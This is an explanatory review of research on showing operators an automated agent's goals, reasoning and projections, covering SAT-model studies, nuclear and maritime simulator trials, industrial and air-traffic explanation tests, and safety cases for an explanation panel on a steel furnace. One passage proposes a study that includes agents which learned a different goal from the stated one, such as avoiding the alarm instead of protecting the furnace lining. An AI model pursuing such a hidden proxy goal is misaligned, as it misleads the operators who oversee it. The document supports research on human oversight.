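Research on what to show operators has relied heavily on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, traces it partly to belief-desire-intention agents and partly to a theory of how people keep track of a situation. In that theory, a pilot first notices three enemy aircraft, then understands what their formation means, and finally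 predicts what they will do. The SAT model has three corresponding levels of information about an agent:

- Level 1 covers its current state, goals, intentions and proposed action.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty.

For the furnace, Level 1 might be "cutting the power to 11 megawatts to protect the lining". Level 2 would add that the roof sensor reads high and the load is light. Level 3 would add that the metal should reach 1,615 °C in thirty minutes, give or take 10 degrees. The preceding steps have no level of their own, although the agent's past performance can appear in Levels 2 and 3. The model does not require all three levels in every situation. Bhaskara notes that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

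Experiments usually add the levels cumulatively, so one group sees Level 1, the next sees Levels 1 and 2, and so on. Because every group sees the goal, these experiments can measure what reasoning adds for people who already know the goal, but not what the goal itself adds.

The first results suggested that showing an agent's reasoning helps. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants chose between two plans for directing uncrewed vehicles. Adding the agent's reasoning raised the rate at which they correctly accepted its advice by 11 percent, to 87 percent. Also adding its uncertainty raised the rate only to 89 percent. But more information sometimes made things worse. In a study by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended changing a convoy's route because of dense fog. One version of the display also gave the time of the fog report, which seems to have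 confused people about whether the report still held.

### A test with 200 decisions per person

A larger experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), shows what reasoning and projections can add. On each mission, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicles. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers told the students only that it was "reasonably reliable" and might not always recommend the best plan. The students had 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice, and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

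Every student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one. All of them knew the Recommender's goals. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. The results below are for the 64 students who were not shown the Recommender's confidence.

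| | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The Recommender gave right advice in 75 of 100 missions, so accepting every recommendation would have produced 75 correct decisions. High transparency raised the number of correct decisions from about 82 to between 86 and 87. The students also worked faster, found the task less demanding and trusted the Recommender more.

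However, almost all of the gain came from accepting more correct advice. The students still accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations, even though the high-transparency display contained the evidence against them. For instance, if the Recommender had overlooked the rain, its chart had no rain symbol. Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle, since correct decisions took less than half of the 25 seconds. In a plant where accepting wrong advice can wreck the furnace, this display would save time and reduce needless rejections but would not prevent the worst errors.

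Other experiments had less favourable results. The 2024 paper cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more transparent advice rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. It also cites Gegoff and colleagues, who found that more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a system they knew to be less reliable, but not from a more reliable one. People may check the reasoning only when they expect errors. If so, operators would be least likely to check it when their agent has been right all month.

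Stating the Recommender's confidence did not improve decisions overall. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the other 67 students saw on each mission whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected 74 percent of its wrong advice when it was "somewhat" confident but only 64 percent when it was "highly" confident.

### Criticism of the model

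Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, write in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. That claim is hard to reconcile with Bhaskara's review from the same year, which includes studies in which the extra information made performance worse.

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the validation studies in 2020 and judged it premature to accept the model as a basis for design. Researchers disagreed about what belongs at each level, and some displays showed the same information at two levels, so a finding that "Level 2 helps" may refer to different information in different studies. The effects on workload and trust were also inconsistent. Several studies did not report situation awareness, which the model is named after, and those that did found weak effects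 or none.

Skraaning and colleagues also object that the studies lacked a baseline group with no transparency information, so researchers cannot tell what Level 1, which includes the goal, contributes. The 2024 experiment also lacked this baseline. It added reasoning and projections together, so its results support giving people more than the goal but do not show that the model divides information between levels correctly.

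Some researchers have stopped testing Level 1 alone. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* leaves it out because it had "consistently resulted in poor outcomes". This is reasonable when looking for the best display, but the poor outcomes show only that stating the goal alone is not enough. People might do even worse with the reasoning if they did not know the goal.

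### An experiment that would isolate the goal

To find out what stating an agent's goal contributes, researchers could compare four groups of participants. One group would see only the goal, one only an explanation of the agent's actions, one both, and one neither. The explanation should describe the circumstances without hinting at the goal. For example, it could mention a high roof temperature, but not "to protect the lining". A placebo text of similar length should replace each missing item. The task must also leave several goals plausible, because the groups would be too similar if participants could guess the goal from the setting.

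The study should include some agents that behave as their engineers intended and others that learned something different, such as a furnace agent that avoids triggering the alarm instead of protecting the lining. Participants would read the same true statement about both kinds: "The engineers trained this agent to protect the lining." A first version could use the agents from *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, whose reward functions are known. Participants could predict what the agent will do when increasing output conflicts with protecting the lining, then decide whether to let it continue or take over. Goal identification would not work as a measure, because two of the groups will have just read the answer.

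Invented results show why both kinds of agent are necessary.

| Correct decisions to continue or take over | Agents that follow the stated goal | Agents that depart from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither goal nor explanation | 60% | 55% |
| Goal only | 75% | 40% |
| Explanation only | 68% | 66% |
| Goal and explanation | 82% | 58% |

When agents follow the stated goal, stating it adds 15 points without an explanation and 14 with one. When agents depart from the goal, stating it subtracts 15 points without an explanation and 8 with one, because participants believe the statement and overlook the behaviour. Researchers who tested only well-behaved agents would recommend putting the goal on every screen, while those who averaged over both kinds would find a gain of 1.5 points and might conclude that the goal makes no difference. In this example, the explanation helps most when the stated goal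 is misleading, adding 18 points compared with 7 or 8 for the well-behaved agents.

Real results could look quite different from the invented numbers. Hilpert and colleagues note that the goals observers attribute to an agent may reflect the observers' own interpretation of the task, so a stated goal may have less influence than it does in those numbers.

Each participant should be in only one group, because she cannot forget a goal once she has read it. She can still judge both kinds of agent. Someone who catches one agent departing from its goal will be suspicious of the next, so researchers should vary the order of the agents and also analyse each person's first decision separately.

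The study would have to be fairly large. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, researchers planned for an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, based on earlier comparisons of low and high transparency. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of that size from stating the goal, the study would need about 43 people in each of the four groups, or 172 in all. Testing whether an explanation changes the effect of stating the goal would mean comparing two differences, so detecting a change of 0.43 standard deviations would take four times as many people, about 680. No steelworks employs that many furnace operators, so most participants would have to be students or members of the public, who would first need to learn enough about the furnace to see why its lining matters.

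## What tests with professional operators have found

Professional operators are few and hard to recruit, so most researchers test explanations on students or people recruited online. The studies with professionals come mainly from nuclear power, shipping, the process industry and air traffic control. Only one of these studies, with operators in mining and paper pulp, tested explanations of a learned model. The others used conventional automation with rules written by engineers, an optimisation program, or displays that researchers made for the experiment.

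### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed crews in simulators of a whole nuclear plant, using conventional automation in all three experiments. The first two experiments covered devices that act on single components or small groups of them. These were controllers, which hold a temperature or pressure steady, interlocks, which block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation, and automatic programs, which switch components on or off in a fixed order. When operators cannot see these devices act, they cannot easily tell whether a command had no effect because a valve failed or because an interlock blocked the command.

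The new displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and extra screens let operators follow the controllers and programs in detail. In the third experiment, automated procedures ran the plant during a start-up from cold. Two additional displays showed the automation's current step, its past and upcoming actions, and any alerts. Crews without these displays had to work out the plant's state from its ordinary readings. The table gives the results as reported in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), a review of experiments on transparency. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

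| Effect of more transparency | Single components (experiments 1 and 2) | Whole plant (experiment 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation awareness | No change in the first, better in the second | No change |
| Workload | Lower | No change |
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Completing the task, such as a start-up sequence | Better | No change |
| Noticing deviations in the process | Better | Worse |

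The first two experiments suggest that giving reasons helps. Situation awareness did not improve in the first, where the system reported only which equipment had failed, but it did in the second, where spoken messages also gave the cause. However, the crews rated their own awareness on a questionnaire that, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir point out, may measure confidence more than awareness. The faster responses and better detection are firmer evidence.

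The third result matters most for the furnace, because automation that runs a whole plant resembles the furnace agent more than a single controller does. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with such agents. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir suggest that transparency may have failed because operators lacked the capacity to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and because the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

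Both reasons are plausible, but the third experiment differed from the others in too many ways to confirm either. Its automation had more authority, the information was on separate screens, and the crews may have lacked practice. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the same two researchers describe a 2009 start-up experiment that is probably this one. Its operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant, and might have learned in time when the agent's displays were worth checking. For the furnace, the cautious design would put the agent's reasons beside the temperature readings instead of on a second screen, although none of the three experiments compared the same information in both places.

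Designers cannot count on more automation to free operators' attention for reading its displays. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two simulator studies of nuclear plant emergency procedures that compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that proceeds unless the operator objects. The more independent version sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios, particularly those with simpler tasks, it increased workload and time pressure. Neither study tested automation that gives explanations.

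### Navigators reading a collision-avoidance system

On ships that steer themselves, a navigator would check the system's plans and intervene if necessary. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

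The displays were apparently a mock-up. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, describes them as interface concepts that the researchers developed in workshops with five navigators. The thesis is about supervising AI-enabled ships, but the experiment tested how well people read the displays, so it cannot show whether the explanations were faithful to a working model.

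More transparency improved situation awareness without raising workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but with enough information on the display, navigators understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simple traffic. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, so van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses. The experiment measured how well and how quickly navigators understood the system, so it doesn't show whether they would have overruled a dangerous plan.

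### Control-room operators and a learned model

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a learned model on 14 control-room operators, the intended users. The model, a transformer (a type of neural network also used in language models), forecast how an industrial process would develop. Some of the operators worked in flotation, which separates minerals from crushed ore, and the others in delignification, which turns wood into paper pulp by removing the substance that binds its fibres.

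The operators used a dashboard with four views: the forecast alongside the sensor data, the likely range of the result, the importance of each sensor, and the full record of any sensor for a chosen period. For safety reasons, they sat in a room away from the running process. They first described aloud what they saw. Then the researchers covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations, which is a form of forward simulation.

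Most of the operators hardly used the explanations. Of the 13 for whom the paper reports this step, only four relied on sensor importance or similar information about the model. The other nine looked at the sensors they normally watch and predicted where the process was heading. With so few people, the true share who would use the explanations could be from about 10 to 60 percent.

Lack of time is unlikely to be why some operators didn't use the explanations, because these processes are slow. In pulp production, an operator's adjustment typically takes several hours to take effect. Brorsson and colleagues suggest that operators who did not fully understand the explanations fell back on familiar methods. The four who used the explanations had also shown a better understanding when describing the dashboard. All the flotation operators had trouble finding what they needed, and follow-up questions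 showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally consult.

This behaviour also makes experts' forward-simulation results hard to interpret. Suppose the furnace model correctly forecasts 1,600 °C. An operator who ignores the explanation and predicts the furnace's temperature from experience will match the forecast and appear to understand the model. If a drifted sensor leads the model to forecast 1,640 °C, the same operator will still say 1,600 °C. She will score as wrong on the test, although she is right about the furnace. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, which would separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the process.

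The operators did find one use for the importance scores, as a guide to which sensors to examine more closely. This is the check described earlier for the drifted roof sensor. A companion paper on mining and paper operators, *Human-centered Explainable-AI*, found that feature importance alone was not enough, because users needed explanations suited to the person and the situation. Neither result shows that operators made better decisions with the dashboard. Brorsson and colleagues designed their study to test how well different evaluation methods work, and it had no group without explanations.

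### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a program for air traffic controllers that proposes new routes when two or more aircraft would come too close. The program is a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best, and alters and recombines them until it finds a good one. It scores each solution by how long aircraft would remain too close, how long the routes are, and how many changes of direction the controller has to order. Unlike the furnace model, it does not learn from data.

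The 21 participants sat in a control simulator at a French aviation school. Ten were students about to join a control centre. The 11 experts averaged 15 years of operational experience, but seven were instructors and four were former controllers now working in research or training. Everyone saw the program's solutions in two forms. The plain form showed the new routes, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between aircraft. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the program had tried. Green areas marked changes of course that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked changes that did not.

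This heat map helps answer a counterfactual question, unlike a saliency map. A controller who would have turned an aircraft left can see whether that would have been safe. The equivalent for a furnace would be a chart of possible power settings, coloured by whether each would keep the metal below 1,630 °C.

Workload, which the researchers estimated from electrical activity in the brain, was lower with the heat maps (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use the system (p = 0.048). The heat maps made no significant difference to how much participants thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.62) or to a measure of acceptance based on brain activity (p = 0.07). With four outcomes, a simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, so neither positive result would remain significant.

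The interviews were less favourable to the heat maps than the brain measurements were. Experts preferred the plain form and warned that heat maps could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the heat maps more useful for training and planning than for live control. Workload may have been lower because the maps made the proposed routes easier to check, or because participants checked them less. Cartocci and colleagues measured workload and opinions instead of the safety of the controllers' decisions, so their data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

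### The pattern across 17 papers

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed experiments that compared different degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. They searched for papers published from 2000 to early January 2021 and, from 1,575 distinct papers, selected 17 that reported situation awareness, workload or performance. More than half of the 17 concerned military tasks, such as directing uncrewed vehicles.

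The effects varied with what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Papers | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | One study, with mixed results | No change | Often better decisions, but mixed response times |
| Supervise the system and step in | 5 | Same or better | Usually lower, higher in one study | Usually better, but worse in the third nuclear experiment |
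| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

When systems proposed actions, three studies found that people accepted more correct advice and rejected more incorrect advice with greater transparency. No study in the review found that transparency made decisions less accurate, but the review's search ended too early to include the contrary 2021 result from Bhaskara and colleagues, described above.

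Across all three kinds of task, only two studies found that transparency increased workload, though most did not find that it reduced workload. This should reassure designers who fear that more information will overwhelm operators. Results also depended on the measure researchers used. In one study of helicopter and drone missions, transparency improved scores on an established test of situation awareness but not participants' questionnaire ratings of their own awareness.

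The review includes few studies of professionals. Twelve of the 17 papers used people who were not experts in the task, usually students or local residents, and one did not report who took part. Of the four that used experts, two counted ordinary car drivers as experts in driving, one tested the nuclear crews, and one tested airline pilots.

The pilots worked as ground operators, finding alternative landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destinations. An automated flight planner recommended sites, and the pilots had to check whether its plans were valid. They verified the plans less often when the planner was more transparent. This saved effort if the display already contained the information they needed, but removed a safeguard if it only made the plans look more convincing.

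A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues had similar results. It found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation, according to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). Plant managers would still need to know how their operators respond to wrong advice.

### Whether students can stand in for operators

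The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined this problem because it reviews control room designs and needs evidence about the people who will work in them. Its researchers trained students to act as reactor operators under a principle called "equal but different". The students do a simpler version of the task, adjusted so that they experience about the same kind and amount of mental work as an operator does in the full version.

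*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same digital simulator. Both groups checked instruments, watched for changes and operated controls. They did not differ significantly in their overall ratings of workload or in measurements of heart rate, brain activity and blood flow in the brain. Another 30 experts used an older style of simulator with physical controls and a different emergency scenario. Some of their ratings differed from those of the experts on the digital simulator, so the equipment and scenario may also have affected workload.

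Lin and colleagues conclude that students can stand in for operators, but their comparison of 71 students with 18 experts could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The experts generally reported somewhat lower workload, and a larger study might have confirmed that difference.

The analysis also compared how hard the work felt, not how well people did it. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* that using students restricted the tests to tasks based on rules and practised skills. Students could follow a procedure or notice that a value had changed, but lacked the knowledge to reason about an unfamiliar problem in the plant.

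Judging an explanation often requires this knowledge. A student can learn to read a SHAP chart as well as an operator can, so student studies are reasonable evidence about whether a chart is legible or a display is too crowded. But a person has to know how the roof, the metal and the cooling water normally behave together to realise that the roof sensor must have drifted. An experiment that gives students a simple rule for spotting the faulty sensor would remove the part of the task where they differ most from operators.

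Student studies may also overstate how much people use explanations. The participants who predicted an AI's answers from coloured bands had no other basis for their predictions, but most of the mining and pulp operators did not use the explanations because they had their own method. Relying on that method could protect operators from a wrong explanation, but it could also prevent them from benefiting from a good one.

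In a later reanalysis by the NRC, both students and operators underestimated their workload compared with the physiological measurements. Even experienced operators may therefore understate how demanding an explanation panel is when asked about it.

Laboratory findings about automation in general have not always held in realistic settings either. In many laboratory studies, more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at coping when it fails. In a 2018 talk, Jamieson and Skraaning reported two experiments on automated procedures in full nuclear simulators whose results were inconsistent with this pattern. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance during failures. They list possible reasons that experiment could have missed an effect, including that most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed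 operators working in crews. The results are a reason to retest laboratory findings in realistic control rooms, but they do not show that automation is harmless there.

### What simulators leave out

A full simulator lets researchers study failures that nobody could safely cause in a real plant. It also lets them repeat the same failure with different crews, which is necessary for a fair comparison. But operators in a simulator face the failure under different conditions than they would in a real plant.

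*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested formerly licensed operators, with a member of the research team playing the senior operator who directs the crew. Real crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, and having a researcher in charge kept the sessions similar. It also removed much of the crew's freedom to decide together what to do, including whether to believe the automation.

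The largest distortion is in how often errors occur. If a furnace agent makes one dangerous error a year and five operators share the shifts equally, each operator will encounter such an error about once every five years, or once in roughly 8,500 working hours. An experiment with one error in a two-hour session makes errors more than 4,000 times as frequent. Participants also know they are being tested. US nuclear plants use simulators for operators' licence examinations and training, so crews have good reason to expect trouble when they enter one.

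Researchers could make the simulation more realistic by running a full, quiet shift with a single fault near the end. But each operator would then provide only one result, whether she caught the fault. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 65 to 75 percent, the study would need about 325 operators in each group, compared with 64 when each person's score combined many decisions. It would also take about 650 shifts of simulator time. Short sessions packed with faults are therefore often the only practical design, but they leave out the boredom and fatigue that may lead a real operator to stop looking at the panel.

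Short studies also cannot show how habits form. The whole session in the air traffic study took less than an hour and a half, with one practice scenario and one scored scenario for each form of display. That was too short to test the controllers' worry that years of AI support would make them less vigilant and erode their skills. A furnace operator might read every explanation in her first week, then glance only at the top line, and after three months accept the proposed setting before the panel has loaded. Or she might learn with practice to recognise in two seconds the pattern that indicates a faulty sensor.

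Operators may also stop using a system altogether. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, interviewed five pulp-mill operators who had used an earlier, unsuccessful explanation interface. The interface let operators send corrections to the AI, and they said their willingness to do so depended on seeing that their corrections made a difference. An operator cannot tell in a single session whether the system uses her corrections, because the forecasts would have to improve over weeks or months of real production.

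## How much evidence is needed before operators act on explanations

None of the studies of plant operators described so far shows that operators reject more of a learned model's wrong advice when they see an explanation. A plant that wants to install an explanation panel therefore has to gather much of the evidence itself and decide when it has enough. Safety engineers organise such decisions in a safety case.

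### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim that something is safe enough, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the furnace's cooling system, the claim might be that the failure of one pump cannot overheat the lining. The argument would be that a second pump starts within ten seconds and can supply the full flow. The evidence would be records of tests in which engineers switched off the first pump. The claim applies to one use in one setting, so it would not cover the same pumps on a larger furnace.

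In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the 1957 fire at Windscale. Regulators set a goal and let each company show how it would meet it, because detailed rules can lag behind new technology. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into paperwork, and that critics see little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. The value of a safety case depends largely on whether someone seriously tries to find flaws in its argument.

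Ward and Habli (2020), researchers at York, also set out how explanations fit into a safety case in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argue that a system is interpretable enough if it uses the right method in the right context and format. The method must be faithful, and the context covers the time, setting and audience. Their example is a DeepMind system for eye disease, in which one neural network turns a scan into a map of the tissues and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Eye specialists see the map, which resembles a step in their own work, although neither network is itself explained. The pattern has no step to check whether the specialists then catch more wrong diagnoses.

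Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built part of a safety case for a model that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. They ranked the model's inputs and found that the top ones, such as the level of sedation, agreed with medical evidence, while ethnicity, gender and age had little influence. They also computed counterfactuals for one patient and found that at least five readings had to change before the prediction flipped. They took this as a sign of robustness but marked that part of the argument as unfinished because they had tested only one patient. They concluded that explanations contribute useful evidence but cannot assure safety alone. Nobody had yet used the model on a ward, so the safety case did not cover what doctors would do with the explanations.

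### A safety case for the explanation panel

The claim "The operator can use this explanation to reject wrong advice" is too vague to test. A testable version is that operators on shift reject, within two minutes, at least 95 percent of the wrong advice the furnace agent gives because of a faulty sensor, and reject no more than 10 percent of its correct advice. Without the limit on rejecting correct advice, an operator could pass by rejecting everything.

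| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation is faithful to the running system | Tests on the installed version, with a stated replacement for deleted readings | The supplier has retrained the system, but the panel still explains the old version |
| The explanation is stable | Past melts with realistic sensor noise added | A one-degree fluctuation changes the top-ranked sensor |
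| Operators understand it | Operators name the sensor that the advice rests on, including when the advice is wrong | They take a high score for the roof sensor to mean that the roof is hot |
| It helps them reject wrong advice | A randomised comparison with no explanation and with a placebo | The placebo works equally well, or operators reject more advice of every kind |
| It helps on shift | Simulator sessions with other alarms and a real time limit | Operators never open the panel |
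| It goes on helping | Retests after updates, and monitoring | A new kind of fault appears, or operators stop checking |

The claim fails if any of these steps fails. Published results cast most doubt on the fourth. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants overrode 40.0 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Either way, they accepted about six in ten wrong recommendations.

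Habli and colleagues add "confidence arguments", which explain why the evidence for a step is sufficient. For the furnace, engineers would have to say why they believe their list of faults is complete. If every test used a drifted roof sensor, the results would not cover an agent that misjudges a light load. Habli and colleagues also warn that people cannot oversee an AI system properly if they do not feel safe to disagree with it. A manager who reprimands operators for lost production could invalidate the whole case by making them afraid to overrule the system.

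### How many wrong recommendations to test

Suppose operators reject every wrong recommendation in a test. They might still accept one later, and the size of the test limits how often that could happen. If operators accept wrong advice at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

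(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided n is above 30. To show that operators accept less than 5 percent of wrong advice, a plant needs about 60 trials in which operators are given wrong advice and never accept it. Showing a rate below 1 percent takes about 300. If the plant allows for one failure, it needs 93 trials to show a rate below 5 percent.

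The rule assumes independent trials, but trials with the same operator are related. Suppose 14 operators each face 20 wrong recommendations and reject all 280. Treating the trials as independent would give an upper bound of 3/280, or 1.1 percent. To correct for the repeated trials, researchers divide their number by the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

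design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8. The 280 trials provide about as much information as 58 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5 percent.

Longer sessions would hardly help. With 100 wrong recommendations per operator, the test would be equivalent to 67 independent trials, and adding more per operator could not raise that figure above 70. To reach the equivalent of 300 independent trials with 20 wrong recommendations per operator, the plant would need 72 operators, so several plants with the same system might have to pool their results.

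The correlation is uncertain because engineers cannot estimate it from a test without failures, where every result is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. Most published values lie between 0 and 0.2, though the range is wide. If each operator were perfectly consistent, the 14 operators would count as only 14 trials, and the bound would be 19 percent.

A plant should also expect failures. In the experiment with 200 decisions per person, students accepted 27 percent of wrong advice even with the fuller display. Operators who accepted wrong advice at that rate would typically fail within the first four trials. The plant would then have to improve the panel or the training and retest with new cases, since operators would recognise the old ones.

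Whether 5 percent is good enough depends on how often the agent is wrong. If it gives dangerous advice once a year and operators accept 5 percent of it, the plant can expect one accident in 20 years. The agent's error rate usually comes from a test too. If the agent made no errors in 300 recommendations and operators missed none in 60 trials, the upper bounds are 1 percent for agent errors and 5 percent for operator misses. Multiplying them gives one accepted error in 2,000 recommendations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds this way makes the result more pessimistic than 95 percent confidence requires. But the multiplication assumes that operators catch real errors as reliably as test errors, and real ones may be harder to spot.

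### What an explanation is worth

A panel can fall short of the 95 percent target and still be worth having. Decision theory measures an explanation's value by how much it is expected to improve decisions compared with having no explanation. To calculate this improvement, *Explanations are a Means to an End* requires researchers to list the possible actions and situations, estimate how likely each situation is, and score every combination of action and situation. At the furnace, the possible actions are accepting or rejecting the advice, and the possible situations are that the advice is right or wrong.

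In an invented example, the agent makes 100 recommendations, and 10 of them are wrong. Accepting a wrong one costs the plant €20,000 and rejecting a right one costs €5,000.

| Who decides | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Average cost per recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (the plant accepts everything) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | €2,000 |
| Operators without the explanation | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | €1,650 |
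| Operators with the explanation | 3 of 10 | 6 of 90 | €900 |
| An ideal reasoner with all the readings | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | €200 |

The explanation is worth €750 per recommendation. The ideal reasoner, who knows how every pattern of readings relates to faults, does €1,450 better than operators who lack the explanation. This is the most anyone could gain from the readings, and the explanation achieves about half of it.

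The ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the explanation, because software computes it from readings and system output that she has already used fully. Operators can gain because they use the readings imperfectly, and the explanation may direct them to one they would have overlooked. But an operator who can see the melt has information that the readings lack, and a fair calculation of the possible gain has to include that information.

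Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers behind this approach, recommends checking the possible gain before studying the explanation. Engineers can estimate the ideal reasoner's result from past melts, then ask operators to decide some cases without explanations. If either step shows little room for improvement, they can skip the expensive study. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* to design a version of SHAP that highlights information people are not already using. In their study, it reduced errors more than ordinary SHAP did.

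The measure also includes any benefit that a placebo explanation would bring. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reports that, in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, highlighting words with LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. If a placebo panel reduced the furnace's cost to €1,000, the content of the explanation would be worth only €100 of the €750.

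### Whether operators need explanations at all

This dispute is best documented in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

Some researchers would test the system's performance rather than rely on explanations. London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that doctors often use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands well, and that rigorous trials are frequently more reliable than theories about why something works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are also sceptical of explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. According to the summary of their view in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and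 colleagues, 2025), explanations can help people study a model in general but not judge a single case, because users cannot tell whether the explanation of that case is sensible.

The main reply is that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Likewise, the furnace agent's tests might not include a drifted roof sensor. Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between testing and explanations, since developers can test a system thoroughly and use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They think the objection about single cases applies mainly to images, where a pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor can judge whether a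 patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, and an operator can do the same with a named sensor.

These replies show that explanations could help, but simpler automatic checks might help more. Habli and colleagues describe aircraft monitors that switch from an AI component to a conventional one when the AI's performance drops below a threshold. On the furnace, a program could compare the roof sensor with its neighbours and block the advice when they disagree, without anyone reading a chart. Engineers should automate every check they can specify in advance, and judge an explanation by how well it helps operators catch the remaining faults.

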